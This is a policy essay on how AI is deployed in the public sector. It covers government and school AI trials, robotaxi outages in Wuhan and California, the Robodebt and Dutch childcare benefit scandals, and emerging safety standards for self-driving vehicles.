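Trials in government offices are rarer than trials in schools. *Assessing Generative AI Value in a Public Sector Context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 143 volunteers at the Central Bank of Ireland. Some answered questions about an insurance company's financial report, and others analysed a large set of insurance data. Everyone first did a similar task without AI, and the researchers then gave a randomly chosen group a tool built on GPT-4o.

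| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Document task, average quality score | 1.89 | 2.21 |
| Document task, average time | 50 minutes | 33 minutes |
| Data task, average score out of 40 | 36.5 | 32.3 |
| Data task, average time | no significant difference | no significant difference |

Staff with AI did 17% better on the document task and took 34% less time. On the data task, they did 12% worse and saved no time. The quality gain on documents falls to about 12% after adjustment for people's backgrounds and their scores on the first task. The time figures are less reliable than the quality figures because staff timed themselves, while graders scored quality without knowing who had used AI.

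The tool helped most with document questions whose answers were in one section of the report. Staff who had it did worse on questions that required information from the whole report. People who scored in the bottom half on the first task gained the most. Current models are much better than GPT-4o at analysing data, so the loss on that task has probably shrunk or disappeared. But managers would still have to find out which office tasks suit the tool, and this trial suggests that guessing is risky.

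More recent government figures mostly come from asking staff how much time they think they save. Japan's Digital Agency is trying out an AI system called Gennai with 180,000 government employees and estimates that it saves each user about 1.83 hours a week, according to AiSeek's *源内の回答者71.7％が満足、週平均約1.83時間の短縮効果を推計* (2026). Only 6,439 people answered the survey, and 31.2% of them used Gennai rarely or never. Some wrote that AI had made a task slower but the result better, which would count as a failure if only hours saved were measured.

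Pennsylvania trained 175 state employees to use ChatGPT and reported that they saved an average of 95 minutes when using it to draft and summarise long documents (McCue, 2026, *NJSPL Co-Principal Investigator Gregory Porumbescu Co-Authors Report on Government Officials' AI Use*). There was no comparison group, so we cannot tell how much of the reported saving reflects enthusiasm. The American training programme InnovateUS has taught 250,000 public servants about AI. Reboot Democracy's *From Curiosity to Capability* reports encouraging results for their confidence but leaves open whether their everyday work or the services they provide have improved.

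Evaluations can also arrive too late to be useful. Britain's Department for Business and Trade tested an AI assistant called Redbox from December 2024 to March 2025, but its evaluation, *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), came out only in September 2026. By then, AI companies had replaced the models of early 2025 several times.

Keeping a comparison group away from AI is also increasingly difficult. Hill (2026), in *Why we need a Scaling State*, reports a survey of 1,265 British civil servants in which 30% used AI at work. Of those users, 59%, or about 18% of everyone surveyed, sometimes used tools their department had not given them. If 18% of a comparison group use AI anyway and benefit as much as the people who officially have it, the measured effect will be only 82% of the true effect.

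### Organisation or model?

The three tutoring trials fit the idea that organisation matters. The gain was largest where teachers planned lessons around the tool, small where it was one click away, and negative where students could ignore it. But much else differed too:

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | whole classes, aged 13 or older | middle-school pupils behind in maths | undergraduates in many subjects |
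| AI model | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Gemini 3 Pro | Khanmigo | GPT-4o |
| Comparison group | ordinary maths lessons | remedial sessions, often with other software | similar courses without the assistant |
| Effect in standard deviations | +0.26 in eight weeks | +0.06 to +0.08 a year | −0.37 in a term |

The comparison groups may explain much of the difference in results between Sierra Leone and Tennessee. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, so a chatbot there could add more to a lesson than it would in a Tennessee classroom that already has a specialist and good software.

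Sierra Leone also has much less administrative capacity than Tennessee, but the result is weak evidence against the claim that capable governments benefit first, because the trial's organisers did much of the work that a government would otherwise have to do. They trained the teachers and told them how to structure the lessons. Each lesson also needed 18 or 19 working tablets or computers, since classes had about 37 pupils and two shared each device. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) notes that the education ministry supported the trial. However, supporting 24 classes is much easier than equipping and supervising every school in the country.

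Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, make the strongest case for local control. They helped instructors build AI tools for their own courses and randomly assigned classes to use them immediately or a term later. Across 7,200 students, the tools raised scores on exams taken without AI by 0.32 standard deviations. Li and colleagues attribute this to instructors' knowledge of their students, and contrast it with trials in which researchers imposed one tool on everyone. But none of their classes got a centrally designed tool, so the comparison is again between different studies. Their instructors also had a research team to help with the technology. Maryland's instructors could adapt their assistant too, but few changed its default mode.

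One trial compared two versions of a tool within a single study, which is more convincing than a comparison across studies. In *The Double-Edged Sword of AI*, Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte (2025) gave some of 2,440 secondary pupils a chatbot tailored to the curriculum and others a generic one. The tailored chatbot raised the share who completed a module by 9.7 percentage points, while the generic one lowered it by 5.0. The effect on learning was much smaller, as being offered the tailored chatbot raised immediate test scores by only 0.06 standard deviations.

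In a trial of an AI assistant for teachers, pupils whose teachers had the assistant felt less motivated, and those with weaker teachers also scored lower in final exams, according to FutureEd. Alp Sungu, who led the study, suspects that teachers delegated work they should have done themselves. If the same happens in government offices, AI would widen the gap between good and bad administrations. Countries with capable governments would then benefit first, because others might not benefit at all.

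### A trial that would test state capacity

None of these trials varied state capacity. The closest model for a trial that would is *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026), which did not involve generative AI. It studied 83 government boarding schools in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, all of which had Khan Academy. Randomly chosen schools also got a person whose only job was to make it work by keeping the internet connection running, setting up accounts, protecting the weekly practice time, supervising pupils and coordinating the content with teachers.

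Use of the software rose from 7.2 to 47.4 minutes a week, and maths scores rose by almost half a standard deviation over 31 weeks, a larger gain than in any of the AI tutoring trials above. This is strong evidence that support can decide whether schools benefit from a technology they already have. It doesn't show that support matters more than the quality of the technology, because every school used the same software.

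*StudentBench* (2026) varied the other factor. It randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate school, to different AI models, human tutors or no tutoring. Governments could combine the two designs in, say, benefits offices. Every office would get the same AI assistant, but lots would decide whether it ran on an older or a newer model and whether the office got a login only or also a full-time support worker, cleaned-up records and clear rules on who may approve the AI's drafts. Researchers would then count how many more claims each office decided correctly within a week. The results might look like this invented example:

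| Increase in claims decided correctly within a week | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Login only | 2% | 5% |
| Login and full support | 8% | 15% |

Support adds 6 points with the older model, and the newer model adds 3 points in offices that have only a login. In this example support therefore matters more than the model, as the claim predicts. The newer model adds 7 points in offices with support, so support and a better model each increase the benefit of the other.

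Such a trial would have to be large, because 20 people who share an office, a manager and a workload provide less information than 20 people in different offices. If a tenth of the variation in results lies between offices, randomly assigning whole offices of 20 requires 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as many staff as randomly assigning each person separately. Researchers would need about 114 such offices to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations from support. They would need four times as many to detect an equally large difference in how much the newer model helps offices with and without support.

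Even then, the trial would measure what support achieves, not whether a government can provide it. A weak administration might fail to hire or pay the support workers. Researchers could learn something about this by running the trial in several countries through each government's own staff and recording how many of the promised support workers were at their desks after three months.

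## Incident reports: robotaxi stoppages and automated welfare errors

Controlled trials measure a tool's average effect when it works roughly as intended, so they almost never catch a failure that happens once in several years and affects thousands of people on the same day. Most of what outsiders know about such failures comes from police statements, regulators' orders, court cases and the news. These sources also provide evidence that launches don't about whether a government can notice when an AI system goes wrong and stop it, which a government that adopts AI quickly needs to be able to do.

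### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Wuhan is Baidu's largest robotaxi city and had more than 1,000 Apollo Go cars in late 2024. At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police there began receiving calls about Apollo Go cars blocking the road, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Early the next morning, the police blamed a suspected system failure and reported no injuries.

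The usual figure of about 100 cars comes from a traffic police officer, who said in a video published by the Shanghai news outlet The Paper that at least that many were affected. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to get out in heavy traffic. If the fleet was still about 1,000, roughly one car in ten stopped, so either the fault reached only part of the fleet, many cars were off the road that evening, or the count is too low.

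One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road when his robotaxi stopped, and a journey that should have taken 20 minutes took nearly two hours. His app showed the trip as still in progress, and nobody at customer service answered. After about half an hour, a recorded message about a "network issue" played in the car. Wang, in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, also describes videos of other vehicles that had run into the backs of stopped robotaxis.

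One passenger reached an operator through the car's emergency button in under half a minute and walked away, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026). Another said the system cut off his emergency calls and he had to phone customer service more than 20 times before anyone picked up, according to 凤凰网科技 (2026). Baidu's call centre was probably overwhelmed.

Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's servers than had a driving software fault, because so many stopped together. Most Chinese coverage has adopted this explanation, which fits the recorded message, but neither Baidu nor the government has confirmed it. On 2 April, an official at Wuhan's transport bureau promised that the city would publish its investigation's findings. FintecDaily reported in early September that Baidu had still not disclosed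 the cause or what it had changed.

Baidu's customer service confirmed on 1 April that the company had stopped taking orders throughout the city. On 14 April, officials from the industry, public security and transport ministries told local governments across China to inspect their own road tests, according to Xinhua's *China urges orderly road testing of intelligent connected vehicles* (2026). Xinhua mentioned only recent safety events, but Reuters' *Robotaxi Incident Prompts China to Recheck Smart Car Road Tests* (2026) linked the order to the robotaxi incident in Wuhan.

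The national permit freeze is less well documented. Bloomberg reported it on 29 April from unnamed sources (The Star, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, 2026). Companies could not add robotaxis, start new tests or enter new cities, although Pony AI and WeRide kept their existing services running. Reuters could not verify the report at the time, and the ministries did not answer its questions (The Standard, *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*). In July, Bloomberg's sources said that the review had ended in late June and that some cities were issuing permits again. One of the first went to Momenta, a Chinese developer, for trials in Shenzhen (The Star, *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze*, 2026). The freeze almost certainly happened, but no public order gives its dates or legal basis.

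Baidu's cars reappeared in Wuhan in early July, some with safety drivers. By 3 August people could order rides in three districts away from the busy centre, though some users in one of them, Caidian, waited a long time without getting a car. On 18 August Baidu added a warning to its terms that the technology was still being tested. Anyone who orders a ride now accepts the risk of network failures, power cuts and hacking.

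### Waymo in California

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and many Waymo cars stopped at junctions and held up traffic. Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind. Waymo suspended the service that evening and restarted it the next day. The Public Utilities Commission said it was looking into the incident, and neither of the state's two regulators suspended the company's permits.

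A more serious problem arose on freeways, where Waymo began carrying passengers in November 2025. Its cars drove into closed construction zones several times, including on 18 May 2026, and the company stopped freeway rides that month. It filed a recall with the federal safety regulator for the software in 3,871 vehicles and resumed the rides in late July. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it, according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026).

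On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from driving on any freeway in the state without a human driver. The agency called the freeway service an "imminent hazard" because the cars had kept entering work zones after the company's earlier corrections. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo said that nobody had been hurt on Route 101, and that it had restricted freeway driving in its other markets too. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that freeway rides had been available in five of the company's 13 areas.

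On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. It said Cruise had not initially shown it the part of the video with the dragging, a claim Cruise disputed. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

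| Incident | Official response | Time taken | Power used | What officials published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, October 2023 | Permits suspended | 22 days | Conditions of the state permits | The decision and its grounds, the same day |
| San Francisco power cut, December 2025 | Inquiry, no restriction | not applicable | none | No ruling at the time |
| Wuhan, March 2026 | National inspections, then a permit freeze | 14 days to the inspections, about four weeks to reports of the freeze | Control over new permits, with no order made public | A police statement and a summary of the ministries' meeting |
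| Waymo on freeways, November 2026 | Ban on one type of road | 6 days from the first November incident | Change to the state permits | The grounds and the conditions for lifting the ban, six days after the order |

California was not entirely open either, since its freeway order became public only when the San Francisco Business Times reported it. The state also let Waymo return to freeways after corrections that did not work. In August, between the two freeway incidents, the Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's expansion in a letter that included outside parties' responses (Huneycutt, 2026). Publishing such documents makes it easier to see who approved what, but it did not keep the cars out of the work zones.

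California's response was much narrower than China's. The DMV banned one company from one type of road, and the company's surface-street service, with more than half a million trips a week, continued. According to Sierra Daily News, rules the state adopted in April 2026 also let emergency officials declare an area off limits to driverless cars, which must then leave it, and let the DMV restrict the permits of companies that disobey. China's freeze stopped expansion even by companies whose cars had not failed. There was a reason to include them, since other robotaxis may also depend on a remote connection, but those companies cannot easily check their cars for the Wuhan fault if nobody tells them what it was.

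Both kinds of response interrupted service for months. Baidu ran no robotaxis in Wuhan for four months, and Waymo's first freeway pause lasted a little over two. In both countries, a few minutes of bad driving or lost connection delayed the rollout longer than most licensing procedures do.

### Why so many cars stop at once

A robotaxi that loses contact with its operator is supposed to reach a safe state, often by stopping. This is sensible for one car, but 김현민 (2026), writing in the Korean newspaper ETNews and drawing on the Chinese technology site 36Kr, points out that it becomes a hazard for the whole city when dozens of cars stop at the same time.

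Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis and each breaks down on one day in a hundred. If the breakdowns are unrelated, about ten cars stop on a typical day, and more than 25 stop on the same day less than once a century. Now suppose the cars break down just as often, but only when a server they all use fails. Then all 1,000 stop together on one day in a hundred. Each car is equally reliable in both cases, so a regulator could not tell the two cases apart by testing cars one at a time.

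Remote help creates a similar problem even if nothing in the car is broken. Waymo's Californian cars needed help slightly less than once a day each in the third quarter of 2026, if there were 2,100 of them. Suppose that 1,000 cars need help that often and an operator takes a minute to answer. A handful of staff can manage. Then the power fails, and every car needs an answer after each ten minutes of driving. With 20 staff on duty,

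cars that can keep moving = 20 answers per minute × 10 minutes = 200

The other 800 cars stand in the road for about 40 minutes each. If better software let the cars drive for 20 minutes between requests for help, the same staff could keep 400 cars moving. Hiring more people would also help, but a company would have to pay the extra staff while they waited for the next power cut.

Each outside system that a service cannot do without also adds a way for it to fail. A system that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 9 hours a year. If a robotaxi needs five such systems, say a mobile network, a cloud platform, a map server, a signal feed and a payment service, and they fail independently, then

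0.999⁵ ≈ 0.995

and the robotaxi service is down for about 44 hours a year. A system drops out of this calculation if the car can drive safely without it, as Chinese robotaxis probably can without roadside equipment. Nothing public suggests that such equipment contributed to the Wuhan stoppage, where the suspected weak point was the company's own connection.

The same reasoning applies to public services that run on one company's model. When Anthropic had to withdraw two of its models in June 2026, every customer lost them at once. A benefits office that had kept its old procedure could have carried on more slowly, while one that had dismissed its clerks might have had to close. Governments that reorganise quickly around a single system therefore gain more from it, but they also lose more if it becomes unavailable.

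### Robodebt

Automated welfare errors are harder to notice than stopped cars and can continue for years, as they did in Australia under a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The scheme began in 2015 and used arithmetic, not AI. A computer took a person's annual income from the tax office, divided it by the 26 fortnights in a year, and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. If the average was higher, the system treated the difference as unreported income and calculated a debt. The person then had to prove otherwise, often with payslips from years before.

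Consider a student who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then lost her job. She claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reported no income. Her annual income was A$26,000, or an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. Suppose, to simplify the real rules, that benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. The system would then calculate a debt of

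13 × 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$5,850

although she owed nothing. The method is right only for people whose income is the same every fortnight, and those on benefits are among the least likely to have such an income.

Officials had long used the tax data to find cases worth checking, but staff investigated each one. Once the computer did most of the checking, the number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from some 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million from 381,000 of them. A royal commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

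Holmes's 2023 report explains why the scheme survived for so long. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the law did not allow this kind of averaging, but the proposal that ministers approved in 2015 did not mention the problem. The budget relied on large savings from the scheme, so stopping it would have created a shortfall. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. The government kept its method and did not file an appeal, which might have led to a binding judgment. It conceded only in November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato.

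### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax office, which pays childcare benefits, used a learning algorithm to score applications by how likely they were to contain mistakes or fraud. The riskiest went to an official for checking. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the algorithm took into account whether applicants had Dutch citizenship and gave foreigners higher risk scores. The official saw the score but not the reasons for it, and so had little to guide the check except suspicion.

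The harm came from the score combined with the tax office's interpretation of the law, under which parents who could not account for a small part of their costs lost the whole benefit. A mother who had received €10,000 and lacked a receipt for €300 could have had to repay all €10,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted this interpretation until October 2019. Families lost their homes and jobs, and some lost custody of their children. Early estimates put the number of wrongly accused parents at about 26,000, and the government has since recognised more than 40,000 as victims.

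Many of them came under suspicion because investigators believed that their childcare agency was fraudulent and officials then treated all its customers as suspects, so the algorithm was not responsible for every case. A parliamentary inquiry in 2020 blamed ministers, officials, judges and parliament itself. As in Australia, an insider had objected. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax office, wrote in a 2017 memo that the office had acted wrongly and ought to compensate parents, but her superiors did not act on it. Journalists, lawyers and a few members of parliament eventually forced the facts out, and the government resigned in January 2021.

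Australia and the Netherlands have two of the more capable administrations in the world. Both could link databases, send hundreds of thousands of letters and collect the money, while a weaker state might have failed at the first step. But they lacked the capacity to correct mistakes. A definition of state capacity that counts only building, staffing and enforcement would rank them highly even while the errors continued.

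Robotaxi regulators acted within days or weeks, while the governments in the welfare cases took years. One reason is that a stopped car blocks people who have nothing to do with the company, and they call the police, while a wrong debt notice reaches one person at home, who may assume the mistake is hers. Another is that the DMV does not run Waymo, so the department loses little by restricting it. In the welfare cases, the government ran the system, counted on the money and decided whether to listen to complaints, and the people it harmed could not switch to another provider. This matters for government AI projects such as those in Ukraine and the Emirates, where the state also both runs the service and judges complaints about it. An outside body with access to the logs and the power to suspend a service would help, though Dutch parents could appeal to courts and lost there for years.

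### Counts without rates

The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page for Baidu lists the Wuhan stoppage but not the number of normal trips, so it gives no failure rate. Incident counts are also a poor basis for ranking countries because reporting differs between places. California requires companies to report many problems, and local journalists follow the cars closely, so a long list of incidents there may partly reflect good reporting. The cause of the Wuhan stoppage is still undisclosed, and smaller stoppages elsewhere may have gone unreported.

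Crash rates account for distance driven, which makes them more useful than incident counts. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers over the same distance. A study by Waymo researchers of 56.7 million driverless miles, published in 2025, found 85% fewer serious crashes, and also found reductions for cyclists and pedestrians. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said in November 2026 that Apollo Go's safety record was about ten times that of human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026). Waymo's figure is much easier to check than Baidu's because Waymo publishes the data and methods behind its comparison.

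Comparisons between robotaxis and human drivers depend on the benchmark. Many people never report minor crashes, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. Robotaxis avoid some difficult roads and weather, which makes them look safer by comparison unless researchers compare them with humans on similar streets. Waymo's researchers try to adjust for both, and the gap in injuries is large enough that it would probably remain even with a fair amount of error.

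Comparing death rates takes longer because deaths are so rare. About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States. If robotaxis were equally dangerous, the chance of driving N million miles without a death would be e^(−0.012 × N), which falls below 5% at about 250 million miles. Waymo drives about 50 million miles a quarter, so it would need five quarters without a death to show with reasonable confidence that it is safer than the average driver. It would need more to show that it is safer than human drivers on slow city streets, who kill fewer people per mile.

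But even a complete crash record would leave out most of the incidents in this section. Police reported no injuries in Wuhan, and Waymo's cars hit nobody in the construction zones on Route 101. A regulator could measure stoppages by counting the hours that robotaxis block traffic per million km driven. If 100 cars each blocked the road for two hours in Wuhan, which is probably too high, the total was 200 hours, or about 6 hours per million km over the 34 million km that Baidu's robotaxis now drive in a quarter. It is hard to tell whether this is worse than ordinary cars, because cities rarely publish how long human drivers' breakdowns block the road.

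## Rules and standards: how early deployment shapes safety norms

Regulators in Wuhan and California restricted robotaxis only after the cars had blocked roads or driven into construction zones. Safety norms ought to apply before such incidents happen. These norms are shared expectations, written into law or standards or held informally, about how safe a system must be and how its maker shows this. It is unclear who will set them, because the countries that use AI first are often not the ones that build the best models. Builders know their systems best, but any government can keep a system off its streets. Self-driving vehicles are a useful case to study because China, the United Nations and Britain have all drawn up safety rules for them.

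### Three sets of rules for self-driving vehicles

China issued its first mandatory standard for self-driving systems on 30 July 2026. It applies to new models from 1 July 2027 and to all models a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulations. The standard covers both Level 3 cars and Level 4 vehicles such as robotaxis. Manufacturers must show that their systems drive at least as safely as a qualified and attentive human.

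The industry ministry describes three checks in Beijing Youth Daily's *自动驾驶系统研发验证过程中须开展道路试验* (2026). Inspectors examine how the company manages safety, from design until after the sale, and review its safety file for the vehicle. An independent laboratory then tests the vehicle on a track, on public roads and in simulation.

The company makes its main argument in a safety case, which links every claim to reasons and evidence (Internet Info Agency, 2026). For example, a company might claim that its car will not hit a scooter that comes out from behind a bus. Its reason could be that the car slows down wherever something blocks its view, and its evidence could be results from thousands of simulated junctions and a few hundred track runs.

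Sun Hang, who helped draft the standard, told Xinhua that a Level 3 car must check whether the driver is in the seat, is wearing a seat belt and is fit to take over. It has to use at least two signs, such as closed eyes or a lowered head, and decide within 30 seconds, the time a car travelling at 120 km/h takes to cover a kilometre.

Level 4 systems may not rely on remote staff to drive. According to 凤凰网科技, the final draft of June 2026 required a car to respond reasonably on its own when its connection is unstable or remote help fails. TechNode, a Chinese technology news site, reports that the published text also covers remote assistance. A car in trouble should stop in a safe area or at the roadside, and may stop in its lane only if the failure is too severe for it to do either. If lost connections caused the Wuhan stoppage, Baidu would now have to show that its cars can get out of the way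 without their servers. However, even a car that works properly may have nowhere to pull over on an elevated road with no hard shoulder.

The United Nations rules come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, where governments agree on common technical rules. In June 2026 it approved two texts on self-driving systems. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that they have the same technical basis but different legal force. UN Regulation 185 will bind the countries that apply it, and those countries accept each other's approvals. They are likely to include the European Union's members, Japan and South Korea. The other text is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada, and each government decides whether to turn it into national law.

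UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said the rules should take effect within about a month, but the binding regulation will take longer. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) notified governments that the regulation will be considered adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

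Under both UN texts, the manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It needs an audited safety management system, a safety case, a data recorder in the car and a way to monitor its vehicles after the sale. China has added standard test scenarios, some involving electric bicycles, while the UN texts do not set fixed test procedures. Fixed tests are easier to run and compare, but companies can tune their cars to pass them. A safety case can cover far more situations, but the regulator needs experts who can find its flaws.

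Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024 and sets up checks at three stages. First, the vehicle needs type approval, which certifies that the model meets technical rules. Those rules will include the UN regulation. The transport secretary must then decide that the vehicle can travel safely and legally without a human watching the road before authorising it. Once it is in use, a regulator monitors it and can impose penalties, and independent investigators look into incidents.

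On 17 June, the UK transport department published *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper with ten draft principles for deciding whether to authorise a vehicle. Among other things, cars should obey temporary restrictions at roadworks and respond safely to instructions from the emergency services. These are the two situations that led California to ban Waymo from its freeways. The public could comment until 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The department planned to consult separately on how companies will apply for authorisation.

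| | China | United Nations | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Final text, applies to new models from July 2027 | Binding regulation open to objections until late January 2027, template approved in June 2026 | Act in law since May 2024, principles published as a draft |
| Human benchmark | Qualified and attentive driver | Competent and careful driver | Careful and competent driver |
| Who must prove it | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Company responsible for the vehicle |
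| Who checks | Inspectors and independent laboratories | National approval authority or an assessor | Approval authority, then the transport secretary |
| Before what stage | Sale of the model | Sale of the model, where a country applies the rules | Driving without a human watching |
| Lost connection | Car must cope by itself | Car must have a safe fallback | No specific principle |

The human benchmarks are almost identical, so the main differences are in who checks the proof and how. In China, a robotaxi company will still need a city's permission to operate. Shanghai issued new rules for tests and demonstration services in October 2026. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide compiled with the help of AI models, reports that a company must send someone to a stranded driverless car within 15 minutes and have one remote safety officer per car or, with special approval,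 one for every three cars.

Shanghai's staffing rule would have a large effect in the invented power cut from the previous section, where 20 staff could keep only 200 of 1,000 robotaxis moving. At one officer for every three cars, the company would have 334 people on duty, who could answer

334 answers per minute × 10 minutes = 3,340 cars

or more than three times the fleet. But the rule is expensive, and it doesn't help if the cars lose their connection to the officers.

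### How a norm travels

A company that takes its system abroad may carry its home country's rules with it. Baidu began testing robotaxis in London in July 2026, with safety operators on board, according to TechNode's *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time* (2026). The taxi app FREENOW, owned by the American company Lyft, plans to offer public rides with Baidu from 2027. By then, Baidu's new models in China will have to meet the Chinese standard. Using the same software in both countries would probably be cheaper, so London could get cars that cope with lost connections even if British law does not require it.

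This is still a prediction, since the London tests show that a product has spread to another country but not that a rule has. Rules may also spread in the other direction. The British draft would require any comparison with human drivers to use data from places similar to those where the car will operate, so Baidu could not rely only on its record in Wuhan.

Waymo's evidence has already influenced Britain's transport department, although driverless cars do not yet operate there on any scale. The British paper cites the company's American crash study and an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers. The department used these figures to argue that a careful human driver is a realistic benchmark for a machine, but warned that they come from one operator and may not hold in Britain.

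Technical standards and copied laws are better documented routes. In January 2026 China's representative told a UN working party that the country's national rule was based on the UN draft, with more detailed provisions, according to meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The Chinese ministry says that China led the work on the UN draft, but this is at best incomplete, since a Japanese official co-chaired the drafting group. China helped write the draft and also based its national rule on it.

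Britain has tried to influence the UN rules although it has few self-driving cars. The UN text does not specify how to recognise a competent and careful driver. In May 2026 Britain proposed guidance that would let manufacturers use different methods, including a list of good driving behaviours, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). Britain's own draft principles, published two weeks later, use such a list. The British paper also cites the Dutch vehicle authority, which is considering a benchmark based on drivers good enough to train as driving examiners.

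The binding UN regulation lets countries adopt another country's approval decisions as well as the rules themselves. A small country with no laboratory can accept a car approved elsewhere, and so benefit from the approving country's state capacity, but it gives up some control. At the January meeting, Switzerland's representative asked whether certain powers of approval authorities would extend to the countries that receive an approved car. Britain's representative answered that only the authority that grants the approval has them. A carmaker might therefore seek approval from the authority it expects to be most lenient.

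Government procurement could plausibly shape safety norms, but there is little evidence that it does. A government that buys an AI system can write safety requirements into the contract, and the supplier may then build them into the product it sells to everyone. The Heilongjiang police set a similar requirement when they ordered software that could handle 30 million faces, but it concerned capability, not safety. Procurement probably matters more for chatbots and benefits systems than for robotaxis, because robotaxi companies mostly need a licence from a government, not a sale.

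A country can deploy a technology early and still use rules that others wrote. So far, countries with large car markets and experienced regulators have had the most influence on the written rules. In November 2026 Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, Britain and the United States jointly asked for a mandate to amend the UN texts, with the last round of proposals due by January 2029. The United Arab Emirates was not among them, although WeRide had been running a fully driverless commercial service in Abu Dhabi since late 2025 (Wang, 2026, *Major autonomous driving players surpass 1,000-unit robotaxi fleet*).

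The United States has no federal safety rule for self-driving systems, but it has great influence because Waymo's driving there produces much of the evidence that other countries use. In its notice *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, asked the public how the draft UN regulation might conflict with American standards or affect innovation. Governments that sign up to such regulations are expected to start turning them into national law or explain in writing why they cannot.

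### Do fast deployers lower their standards?

A government that wants robotaxis quickly has a reason to set looser requirements for the companies that run them. Those companies choose where to operate, and if two cities have the same demand, they may pick the one with easier rules. Chinese cities already compete for AI companies by offering computing vouchers, and they could offer lenient licences too.

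The best evidence for this argument is a decision by Britain, which is not a fast deployer. The Act allows the government to set a standard above that of a careful and competent driver, but the draft principles set it at exactly that level. The transport department argued that a higher standard would go beyond the UN rule and delay deployment and its road safety benefits. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported the careful and competent standard and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a more ambitious one.

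Britain did not lower an existing requirement, and its benchmark, a careful driver, is safer than the average driver, who is sometimes tired, distracted or drunk. Elsewhere the rules have mostly become stricter as deployment has grown. China replaced a voluntary standard with a mandatory one, and Texas added state authorisation in 2025. California, which has demanding permit rules, has the most Waymo cars. These examples make a general race to the bottom unlikely, but regulators may still make concessions that nobody publishes, such as asking fewer questions about a safety case.

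### Does deployment lead to better rules?

Another argument is that governments learn what to regulate by letting companies operate. Britain's decision not to set a numerical safety target for self-driving cars supports this. Some respondents wanted a rule requiring a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, but the department expected British trials to be too small to show whether a company had met it.

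A small trial may not show whether self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. Suppose that human drivers have one injury crash per million miles, and that a trial of 100 cars covers 4 million miles in a year. Cars as safe as humans would average four crashes, and cars twice as safe would average two. But cars only as safe as humans would still have two or fewer crashes about 24% of the time. Over 50 million miles, roughly what Waymo drives in a quarter, the averages would be 50 and 25, and cars no safer than humans would have less than a one in a thousand chance of 25 or fewer crashes. A country without large fleets has to judge cars by their behaviour in tests or rely on another country's statistics.

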